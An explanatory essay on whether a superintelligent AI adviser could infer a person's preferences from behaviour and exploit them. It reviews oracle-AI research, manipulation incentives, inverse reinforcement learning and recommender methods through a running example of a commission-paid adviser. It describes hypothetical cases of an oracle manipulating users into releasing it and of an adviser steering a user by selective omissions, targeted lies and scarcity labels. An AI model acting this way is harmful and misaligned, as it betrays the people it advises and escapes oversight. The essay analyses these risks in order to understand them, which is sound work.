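# Can a superintelligent system infer human preferences from behaviour and exploit them through its advice?

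## The question and the ideas it rests on

Preference inference is the practice of estimating what people value from what they do. Recommender systems depend on it to pick videos, products and news for their users. Whoever holds a good estimate can use it to give a person good advice, but also to predict which recommendations she will accept against her own interest. A superintelligent system is one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including predicting people. The question is whether such a system could infer people's preferences from their behaviour and exploit those preferences through advice alone.

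### Maya's weekends

Suppose Maya asks an AI adviser how to spend her free weekends. The adviser has two years of records showing what she booked, what she cancelled and which messages she opened before she paid. A climbing school pays the adviser a commission for every course the adviser sells. Maya's friends go walking on the Saturdays she has free, and joining them may suit her better than climbing. The adviser can only send her written advice, and she decides what to do and makes any bookings herself.

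Maya's *preferences* are what she values or would enjoy. Researchers write them as a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each outcome. For illustration, let the walk be worth 8 to her, the climbing course 5 and a weekend at home 3. Her *decision process* turns those values into choices, including mistaken ones. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, call it the "planner" and write it p. Applying p to R gives her *policy*, π = p(R), which is the probability of each choice in each situation.

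A *bias* is a systematic error in p that makes a person choose something other than what she values most. Suppose Maya tends to book anything labelled "two places left". If her planner were perfectly rational, she would book the walk, which she values most, whenever it was on offer. Instead, she books the climbing wall when it has that label.

The records are samples of π and contain neither R nor p. Asking Maya isn't a reliable way to learn her preferences because, as Gorman and Armstrong point out, people often fail to state what they really want. Inferring her preferences directly from her bookings assumes that she chooses rationally, and the label shows that she doesn't always.

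An adviser can build two kinds of model from such records. A *preference model* estimates R, such as that Maya would enjoy the walk more than the course. A *response model* estimates what she will do after a given message or experience, for example that she books six times in ten with the label and two times in ten without it. The response model need not estimate what she enjoys. A shop that tests two versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells more has only a response model.

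### Three claims in one question

The claim that a superintelligent adviser could turn Maya's preferences against her has three parts: the system can infer what she values or how she decides, it can exploit what it has inferred, and its design or training leads it to select advice for the adviser's gain. The third part doesn't require the system to have feelings. The gain is whatever quantity the system works to raise, which is commissions in Maya's case and may be viewing time or user approval in others.

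One of these claims can be true while another is false. A system might know Maya's tastes precisely and still fail to influence her, because she asks her friends before she books anything. The shop with two web pages influences its customers without knowing what they value. And a system that can both infer and exploit preferences may have no tendency to do so, if nothing in its design or training favoured sales.

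So each claim needs its own evidence, and some experimental evidence supports separating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its efficacy (how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it). In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict efficacy. The efficacy measure includes changes produced by good reasons, so it does not measure exploitation alone. Even so, the number of manipulative sentences in a transcript is poor evidence of how the conversation affected the person.

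The claim about wanting also depends on whether a system acts on its incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people, roughly, when influencing them raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may still not act on that incentive, because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on some other strategy. So showing that the commission rewards bad advice is only part of showing that the adviser will give it. Whether a system might also acquire aims that nobody gave it is a separate question.

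### From safe oracles to dangerous answers

The worry about advice grew out of a proposal to make AI safer by restricting it to giving advice. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Such a system has few ways to do damage by itself, and designers can also build it without long-term goals. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists both advantages.

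The objection is that answers are a way of acting on the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the designers have a perfect box, and observes that the system can still affect the world through its answers, though in no other way. In the paper's model, the oracle maximises reward and chooses among many outputs. At least one of those outputs would lead its users to release it, and release brings the highest reward available, so the oracle picks that output.

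The result depends entirely on the assumptions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call deliberately pessimistic. They treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent because a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones, and they admit that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. The model shows what a reward maximiser would do if a persuasive enough output existed, but not that one does. They also say that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news aggregators that feed readers stories reinforcing what they already think.

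An oracle can have a reason to influence its users even if it has no goal of gaining freedom. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, the goal of answering correctly is enough in the standard set-up, because the oracle can make its answer true by issuing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two fixes, but neither suits an adviser well. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns reward only in rare "erasure" events, when nobody reads the answer and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits partly followed any published forecast. The network's error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but not on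 the published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be without its influence.

Maya, though, asks for advice because she wants the answer to influence her. To score the answer to "would the course suit me?" during an erasure, someone would have to send her on the course without showing her the recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medical treatments, where the oracle gives useful answers only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs.

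The other repair, the "low-bandwidth oracle", limits the system to a list of answers, typically very short, that its designers believe are safe. That may stop it from persuading people to release it, but it does little to protect Maya. If the list reads "walk, course, home", then "course" is already the answer that earns the commission. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking this kind of oracle any question where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, which is roughly what a recommendation is meant to do.

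The newest version of the oracle idea aims for a system with no preferences about what happens. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that learns to explain data and estimate probabilities, but acknowledges that an oracle's answers still affect the world through the people who act on them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, training never uses a prediction's downstream effects as a reward signal, so it does not directly favour predictions that steer people. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are among all possible ones.

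That would help with the claim about wanting, but it leaves Maya exposed to whoever runs the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee and say that people could still use the predictor in a system that pursues goals. Suppose the climbing school asks a perfectly honest predictor how likely Maya is to book after each of fifty messages, then sends her the message with the highest probability. The school would have its response model without any component lying or scheming. The design includes a guardrail that withholds outputs when the predicted harm is too high, but somebody would have to decide that a badly spent weekend counts as harm.

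Gorman and Armstrong shifted the concern from a system's answers to what it must learn before it can answer well. They argue that an AI that serves human values has to know R, the reward function that represents those values. R is connected to people's behaviour, π, through p, the planner that turns values into actions, so knowing even part of R lets the system deduce much of π. A system that knows π knows how people will react, and hence how best to manipulate them. The argument also applies to an AI that can only make recommendations.

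The step from preferences (R) to behaviour (π) needs the most scrutiny, because how much R reveals about a person's behaviour depends on how closely her decision process (p) follows it. Knowing that Maya rates the walk at 8 predicts her behaviour well if she chooses rationally and badly if labels drive most of her bookings. Gorman and Armstrong's ranking of the dangers partly reflects this. They argue that a constrained AI is safest when it knows much about R and little about π and p, and they illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. A system that knows only what Maya values has to offer her something she values in exchange for what it gets, whereas one that knows only her errors could get what it wants only by exploiting them. Their argument concerns what a system could do with this knowledge and gives no reason to think it would use the knowledge against her.

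### When is advice exploitative?

*Exploitative advice* is advice that an adviser chooses for its own gain, using what it has inferred about the person, and that leaves her worse off than the best advice it could have given. All of these conditions must hold, and four cases illustrate the role of each.

The adviser gives helpful advice when it works out from Maya's records that she enjoys company more than novelty and recommends the walk. It uses a detailed model of her but earns nothing from the recommendation. This is personalisation, which means using data about a person to fit advice to her, and it is not exploitation.

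If Maya instead values the course at 9 and the walk still at 8, the adviser recommends the course and collects its commission. This is the best advice available to her, so it is not exploitative, even if the adviser considered only the commission. The definition applies to each piece of advice rather than to the adviser, which some readers will find too lenient. An adviser that always follows the commission will give exploitative advice to anyone who would rather walk. To judge the adviser, we have to ask what it would have recommended if the school had paid nothing.

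The true but selective case involves the original Maya, who would enjoy the walk more. The adviser truthfully tells her that the course has excellent reviews and that two places are left. It leaves out the ninety-minute journey and the fact that her friends are free that day, because its response model predicts that mentioning either would lose the sale. Every adviser has to leave things out, but this advice is exploitative because the adviser chose the omissions for their effect on the sale. Carroll and colleagues give a comparable example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in language models, also counts concealing facts as a form of manipulation.

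A lie is exploitative under this definition only if it uses what the adviser has inferred about the person's preferences. If the adviser infers that Maya won't walk alone and so tells her that her friends have cancelled, the advice is exploitative. Telling every customer the same lie about a discount is not, because it uses nothing the adviser knows about them individually. The definition deliberately excludes such mass fraud, which is bad but requires no inference about anyone's preferences.

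Manipulation is the nearest established concept, but it has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues sort the proposed definitions by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The condition "chosen for the adviser's gain" requires something close to intent, and is hard to test for the same reason. Known tests for intent generally require access to the system's objective and its model of the world, and a language model's model of the world can rarely be inspected. Dropping the requirement would also be a problem, because the definition would then include a system that stumbled on a harmful message once while trying things at random.

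The two approaches disagree about covertness. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully assents and coerced if she does not. On the view taken here, advice can be exploitative without being covert. Suppose the adviser discloses the commission and admits that it shows Maya the label because labels work on her. Maya reads this, is annoyed, and books the course anyway. Calling her persuaded seems too kind, and calling her coerced is wrong because she was free to go walking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) is closer to the view taken here, since it defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in judgement and adds only that it often operates covertly.

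They also differ on harm. Carroll and colleagues cite a counterfactual test from Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Suppose Maya would have stayed at home if the adviser had kept quiet. The message about the course takes her from 3 to 5, so by this test it did her no harm. Compared with the best available advice, it left her 3 worse off. The stricter baseline suits advisers because people consult them to find the best option, and an adviser that always left its clients slightly better off than silence would have could still keep most of the value for itself.

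The disagreement is reversed when manipulation benefits someone. If the adviser frightens Maya with talk of loneliness to get her to go on the walk, Akbulut and colleagues would count this as a "process harm", because the message bypasses her capacity to reason, whatever the result. Although one can still object to the method, the advice is not exploitative, because she ends up with the option worth 8 and the adviser earns nothing.

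With the best advice as the baseline, an observer who wants to show that a recommendation was exploitative has to know what Maya values, at least well enough to say that the walk would have been better. Her preferences may also shift once she has tried climbing, and Carroll and colleagues warn that deciding which shifts count as harmful is itself a value judgement. The observer then has much the same problem as the adviser, which is to infer R from a record of her choices.

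## Inferring preferences from choices, and what choices cannot settle

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study people's preferences without asking about them. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she prefers the first. Economists later called this *revealed preference*. It assumes that choices are consistent, so a shopper who has picked the first basket over the second never picks the second while she can still afford the first. Likewise, if Maya books the climbing wall on a Saturday when she could have joined the walk, the adviser infers that she prefers the wall and predicts that she will never choose the walk while the wall has places.

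Maya breaks this rule, because she books the wall when it carries the "two places left" label and goes walking when it doesn't. The adviser could make her choices consistent by treating the wall with the label and the wall without it as two different goods, the first ranked above the walk and the second below. Her records don't rule that out. But any behaviour can be made consistent this way, and in Maya's case it means treating her bias as a preference for labels.

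People also make circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of how language models learn from people's comparisons, lists these cycles among the violations of the standard model and explains that they arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Maya might pick the wall over the walk for the exercise, the walk over the cinema for the company, and the cinema over the wall because it is cheaper. Giving each activity a single number cannot reproduce that pattern.

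### Noisy choice and Bayes' rule

Most current methods replace strict consistency with noise. They assume that a person picks action a with a probability proportional to exp(βu(a)), which gives

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)),

where u(a) is what the action is worth to her and the sum runs over every option b she has. The number β measures how closely her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. With β = 1 and the values from the first section (walk 8, course 5, home 3), Maya would walk on about 95% of her free weekends. With β = 0.1 she would walk on only 43% of them.

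*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces two readings of the same formula to two research traditions. Economists assume that a person always chooses the option she likes best, but that what she likes varies partly from day to day in ways the observer can't see. An early machine-learning method treated the same randomness in her choices as error. Maya's choice probabilities are the same whether she climbs on one weekend in twenty because she is in the mood for it or by mistake, but she has made a mistake that someone could exploit only in the second case.

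Choices also cannot separate β from the scale of u, since only their product enters the rule. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner that assumes the wrong level of randomness infers a reward function that differs only in scale. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because if all of Maya's values are multiplied by the same positive number, the walk still has the highest value.

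An observer can use Bayes' rule with the noisy-choice rule to infer a person's preferences from their choices. The observer lists some candidate preferences and gives each a starting probability. After each choice, it multiplies every candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those preferences would have made that choice, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the adviser starts with even odds on two candidates, and let β = 1. In the first, Maya likes novelty, so a new activity is worth 2 to her and a familiar one 0. In the second, she likes familiarity and the two values are swapped. Offered one activity of each kind, a novelty-liking Maya picks the new one with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and a familiarity-liking Maya picks it with probability 0.12. Because the odds started even, if she picks the new one, the probability that she likes novelty becomes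 0.88. Each choice of a new activity multiplies the odds that she likes novelty by e², or about 7.4, so three in a row bring them to 403 to 1, a probability of 0.998. If she then chose something familiar, the odds would fall to 55 to 1.

The adviser is nearly certain after just three bookings because it considered only two possible sets of preferences for Maya and assumed that she tends to choose what she likes.

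### Sequences of actions

What Maya books in March also affects what she can do in June. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) extends the same inference to sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high total reward under a given reward function. IRL, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Q(s, a) replaces u(a) in the noisy-choice rule. It is the reward for taking action a in situation s plus the expected, discounted value of everything that follows.

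An IRL algorithm typically starts with a candidate reward function, computes how a person with that function would behave, compares the result with the person's recorded behaviour, and adjusts the function. In one standard version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as hours outdoors or evenings with friends. If Maya spent more hours outdoors than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on that feature. It stops when the predicted totals for the features match the recorded ones. Rawat and Rust show that this version is nearly equivalent to a family of models that economists developed independently. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips.

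An observer who knows how a person makes decisions may still be unable to tell how much they value each step in a sequence. Suppose Maya books a dull safety class, worth −1 to her, because it comes with an outdoor trip worth 4. One model of her preferences uses these values, and a second assigns 3 to the class and 0 to the trip. Both total 3, so the models predict the same bookings. If the school drops the trip, the first model predicts that Maya will stop booking the class, and the second predicts that she will continue.

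Rawat and Rust explain that an observer can always shift value between earlier and later steps in this way without changing the predicted behaviour. In the extreme case, the reward equals log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the person takes each action in each situation. This reward fits her recorded choices perfectly, but it combines what she enjoys now with what she expects later.

More data can fix this if it comes from varied conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards become identifiable, up to a constant, once an observer has seen the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. An observer who watched Maya before and after the school dropped the trip could therefore tell the two models apart.

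### Why behaviour cannot be split in only one way

So far the adviser has known how Maya turns her values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer that has to infer this as well as her values. They assume the most favourable case, in which the observer already knows her whole policy π. It can predict what she will do in every situation, so watching her would teach it nothing more. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

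For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, which proves the claim. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

The novelty example shows this if we add a third possible Maya. She likes familiarity, so a familiar activity is worth 2 to her and a new one 0, but her β is −1, so she tends to choose what she likes less. Her weight is exp(−1 × 0) = 1 for the new activity and exp(−1 × 2) ≈ 0.14 for the familiar one. She therefore picks the new one with probability 1/1.14 ≈ 0.88, the same probability as for the novelty-liking Maya. Every booking multiplies the probabilities of these two Mayas by the same number, so their ratio never changes.

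If the adviser initially assigns a 10% probability to β being −1 rather than 1, its probability that Maya likes novelty rises towards 0.9 and stays there, whether it sees thirty bookings or thirty thousand. If it initially assigns both values equal probability, its probability that she likes novelty stays at 0.5. This is the same rescaling as before, but with a multiplier of −1, which reverses the order of her preferences.

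Nobody would take the third Maya seriously, but preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out explanations like hers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. For any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, applying p to R produces π with very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few lines of code also turn π into certain absurd pairs, which are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both p and R adds very little code too, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the correct one.

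The table applies these splits to Maya. For simplicity, suppose she always books the course when it has the label and always walks when it doesn't. The last two columns show what an adviser that believed each split would recommend when the course has the label, and how far following that advice would leave her below the 8 she would get from the walk.

| Split | What it implies about Maya | Recommendation | Her loss |
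|---|---|---|---|
| The true pair (p, R) | She values the walk most, and labels mislead her | Walk | 0 |
| (p_π, 0) | She values nothing and acts out of habit | Anything | Up to 5 |
| (p_g, R_π) | She values exactly what she does, so she never errs | Course | 3 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She dislikes whatever she does, so she always errs | Anything but the course | 0 or 5 |
| (−p, −R) | Her values and her planner are both reversed | Home | 5 |

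Here p_π is the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward function, p_g is a "greedy" planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to each action she takes and 0 to the rest.

The last column shows what Armstrong and Mindermann call *regret*, the gap between the best result available and the result of acting on a mistaken belief. They use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that an observer that can't narrow down R has no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, its regret will be at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function.

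The proved part of the simplicity argument is that, given a reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are among the simplest and the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The claim that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones remains a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the true planner would have to encode that difference. I find the conjecture plausible, but the true and reversed pairs are about equally simple whether or not it holds. Penalising explanations that take long to compute doesn't help either, since versions of the absurd pairs run about as fast as the human policy π.

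The same ambiguity arises when a system influences what people buy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. They say that a system *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. But purchases alone can't refute a rival account that fits them equally well, in which the advert changed what she values and she is now pursuing her new values rationally.

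Even an adviser that earns no commission can go wrong by pushing Maya towards wants that are easy to satisfy. If it gives a small probability to the rival account, it may estimate that this is its best choice, because it gains a lot if the account is right and may lose little if the account is wrong.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One of them, that β is positive, rules out the third Maya.

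Other ties need more specific assumptions. Maya books the course six times in ten with the label and two times in ten without it, so the label raises her odds of booking from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of six. In the noisy-choice rule, that equals adding ln 6, or about 1.8, to βu for the course. The extra 1.8 could be enjoyment, if she has more fun at things other people want to do, or it could be error. Her booking records show the size of the effect, but deciding which it is requires an assumption, such as "a label printed by the seller doesn't make a Saturday more enjoyable".

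Gorman and Armstrong give varied examples of such assumptions. Some are so obvious that nobody thinks to state them: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that isn't a good thing. Others settle conflicts between preferences, for instance by ranking moral values above matters of taste. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too complex to write out by hand, and expect developers to arrive at one by trial and error.

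Another option is to look inside the decision process, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a hand of poker. Alice holds strong cards and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will win, or she wants to flatter him and judges from his confident manner that she will lose. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. Even then, they must assume that the parts of the algorithm mean what they appear to mean. An adviser that has only Maya's booking records can't inspect her decision process.

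The theorem probably matters less for an adviser built on a language model than its wording suggests. It limits what an observer can infer from behaviour plus a preference for simple explanations, but a language model has also been trained on a vast amount of human writing in which people explain each other's motives and mistakes. The model may have absorbed many of the shared assumptions from that writing. The theorem still shows that the assumptions must come from a source other than Maya's bookings, however cleverly those are analysed.

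### When the assumed decision process is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it will never be realistic to build an error-free model of human behaviour, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. For them, the practical question is whether a mostly accurate model of how people decide is enough to infer their preferences mostly accurately.

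*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises earlier results as showing that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function, and that where actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Large errors are therefore possible, but these results don't show that they are typical. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the model was wrong, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

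*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstrator who is only slightly mistaken about her objective, so that a reward function close to the true one explains everything she does. The inferred reward then works about as well in new settings as her own behaviour would. Maya's case is harder because the label changes her behaviour in some situations but not others.

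A bias can even help an observer who models it correctly, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work. If Maya were perfectly rational, her choice of the walk over the wall would show only that she prefers it, not how strongly. But if the adviser knows how strongly the label pulls her towards the wall, and the label makes her switch from the walk to the wall, then her preference for the walk must be weaker than that pull.

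Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one choice to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs and usually treats β as a single constant. In their method a language model estimates the probability D that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the training then uses

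β = logistic(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In the novelty example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the formula gives a β of about 0.02 if the judge thinks a new booking is 90% likely to reflect a bias. The booking then multiplies the odds by only 1.04, so one that Maya made under the label's influence would hardly count as evidence about what she likes. If the judge thinks a bias is 10% likely, β is 0.98 and the booking multiplies the odds by about 7.

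Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to elicit biases, with training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. They report that the resulting models chose unbiased answers more often than models trained in the usual way. This is encouraging, but the researchers had an answer they could treat as unbiased for each example, and nobody has one for Maya's weekends. The reversed split also occurred on the larger set, where the judge sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples for each type of bias, flipping the sign where necessary.

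Another common assumption is that a person keeps the same way of choosing over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people make this assumption, and studies people who are still learning. If Maya has never climbed, her first few bookings reflect her guesses about climbing more than her taste for it.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who learns from experience and may be biased. She repeatedly picks an activity, experiences it as a success or a failure, and updates her beliefs about which activity is best. If she is biased, she misperceives some outcomes. The observer sees which activities she picks but not their outcomes.

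Suppose Maya's climbing sessions go well 80% of the time and her walks 60%, but she registers only half of her good days, so she learns success rates of 40% and 30%. An unbiased person with the same starting beliefs, whose sessions and walks really did go well 40% and 30% of the time, would produce exactly the same pattern of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for every bias of this fixed kind and for records of any length. In their simulations, two machine-learning classifiers and the theoretically best decision rule identified biased users with an accuracy of 0.500, no better than chance, even with up to 800 choices per user.

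The confusion does little harm for some purposes. In this example, climbing ranks above walking whether or not Maya is biased, so an adviser that only has to pick the better of the two can ignore her possible bias. Ignoring it would cause errors when comparing either activity with one whose outcomes she perceives accurately. And if she perceived bad days as good more often than she perceived good days as good, the order of climbing and walking would reverse, which is another form of the sign flip.

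Observers can do better if they intervene. Confirmation bias, for example, makes a person discount bad outcomes more heavily the surer she already is that she likes something. Biechy and colleagues had an observer make an activity fail repeatedly for simulated users. Unbiased users gave it up, while those with confirmation bias kept choosing it, and the two groups were easy to tell apart after 16 to 27 rounds. The test can't detect Maya's fixed bias, however, because she perceives a failure just as an unbiased person would. The method was also not tested on people, and the simulated users were far more patient than people are. Biechy and colleagues admit that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

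### Serving and steering

An adviser needs a model of Maya's preferences to serve her, but it can steer her towards the course with only a model of how she responds to advice. It can learn that model from her behaviour without assuming anything about her values.

Suppose the adviser sends a hundred messages about the course. It can expect sixty bookings with the label and twenty without it, so the label earns it forty extra commissions. All five splits in the table are compatible with the same behaviour, so an adviser that cares only about commissions has no reason to choose among them. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that if the aim is only to imitate someone's behaviour, it doesn't fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are her real ones.

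Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore does not protect Maya. It assumes an observer that already predicts her perfectly, and shows only that this observer may still not know what is good for her. That is a problem only for an adviser trying to help her.

That observer knows how Maya would respond to everything, but a real adviser has only two years of records. Steering her well also requires predicting her response to messages she has never received. The adviser can't tell from her bookings how she would react to "your friends have already signed up", because nobody has ever sent her that message.

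The adviser could try the message on Maya, but she has only about fifty weekends a year. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly four hundred trials of each of two messages. In practice the adviser would test the messages on thousands of customers and learn how people respond on average. That is often enough to make money, but it is less useful for finding a message that works on Maya and few others.

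Otherwise the adviser needs a model that extends to new conditions, and knowing people's preferences then becomes useful for steering them too. Rawat and Rust explain that a model that only summarises behaviour can predict the effects of a change if the record contains enough similar changes. For changes without precedent, economists estimate preferences first. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data offered little evidence of what a lower tax would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their behaviour under other tax rates.

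Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a version trained to imitate earlier behaviour failed completely, but one trained on a separately inferred reward function learned to crawl.

So the asymmetry is smaller than it first appears, because an adviser with a good preference model can anticipate Maya's reaction to things she has never seen. Some asymmetry remains, because an adviser trying to steer her needs a model that predicts well, and a model can predict well even in new conditions while being wrong about what she values.

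The reversed Maya is again the clearest case. Suppose the adviser believes that a shorter journey is worth +1 to Maya and that β = 1. It predicts that offering her a lift to the wall will multiply her odds of booking by e, about 2.7. An adviser that believes a shorter journey is worth −1 to her and that β = −1 makes the same prediction. The two advisers would agree on how any new message built from features they had already studied would affect her choices, but they would disagree about whether the lift benefits her.

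Observing choices under new conditions does separate some other explanations. Maya may respond to the label "two places left" because she reasons that a popular course is probably a good one, or because scarcity pressures her whatever it implies. If she learns that the school prints the label on every course, she will stop responding in the first case but may not in the second. A system trying to steer her therefore has some use for an accurate account of how she decides. It can test which explanation is right without learning which Saturday she would enjoy most.

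The two advisers also get different feedback. The steerer soon learns whether each message worked, because it can see whether Maya books. An adviser trying to serve her has to find out whether she enjoyed the day. It can ask her to rate it, but her rating is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires an assumption about how she arrives at ratings. She may not have had a settled view before being asked. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites research by Lichtenstein and Slovic on how people can form a preference while being asked about it.

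## Predicting what a person will enjoy

To serve Maya, the adviser has to estimate how much she would enjoy a future Saturday. If she has never taken a climbing course, her records contain no rating of one, but many of the customers who have taken one rated it afterwards.

### Other people's ratings

The crudest forecast is the average. If customers give the course 6.5 out of 10, the adviser predicts 6.5 for Maya and for everyone else. *Matrix factorisation*, a standard method in recommender systems, improves on this by giving every person and every activity a short list of numbers. The predicted rating of person i for activity j is

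r(i, j) = m + b(i) + c(j) + x(i) · y(j),

where m is the average of all ratings, b(i) is how far this person's ratings usually sit above or below that average, and c(j) is the same for the activity. The lists are x(i) and y(j), and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The system looks for the numbers that minimise the squared errors on the ratings it already has, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared list entries. The penalty keeps it from treating every accident in the data as a matter of taste.

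Suppose each list has only one number. Customers who rate choir evenings unusually highly also tend to rate the group walk highly and to give the climbing course and solo museum visits low ratings. Fitting the ratings then gives the choir and the walk y = 1, and the course and the museum y = −1. This number has something to do with company, but the system can find it without being told that.

Maya has rated two activities, the choir 1.5 points above what the averages alone would predict and the museum 1.5 points below, so without the penalty her x is 1.5. Let m be 6, her own b be 0, and c be 0.5 for both the walk and the course, meaning customers as a whole like them equally. The formula gives the walk 6 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 8 and the course 6 + 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 5. The system has predicted her true values from the first section, though she has rated neither activity.

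Two ratings are little evidence of her tastes, so the penalty shrinks her x towards zero. With λ = 1 and the activities' numbers held fixed, her x is 3/(2 + 1) = 1, and the predictions move towards the average, to 7.5 and 5.5. After twenty ratings of the same kind, x would be 30/(20 + 1), or about 1.43. The system's predictions for a new customer therefore start close to the average and reflect her own tastes more as she rates more things.

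The method assumes that ratings measure enjoyment. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an observer can't avoid making assumptions of this kind. The method's lists of numbers are also hard for people to interpret and for systems to update in real time, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*.

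*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did, even though the system had only numbers to work with and friends and family knew the person. The researchers thought people would have many advantages over a computer on this subject. According to *It’s No Joke*, a summary of press coverage of the study, they recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and used 33 jokes.

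The algorithm's advantage may have come from its data on many other people's reactions to the same jokes, rather than from a better model of anyone's sense of humour. Some jokes are funnier than others to nearly everyone, and c(j) alone would capture that in the formula. A husband knows his wife well but has probably never seen a hundred people hear the same joke. The experiment compared the algorithm with other people's guesses, so it doesn't show whether a system could beat Maya's own guess about herself.

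### Forecasting one's own feelings

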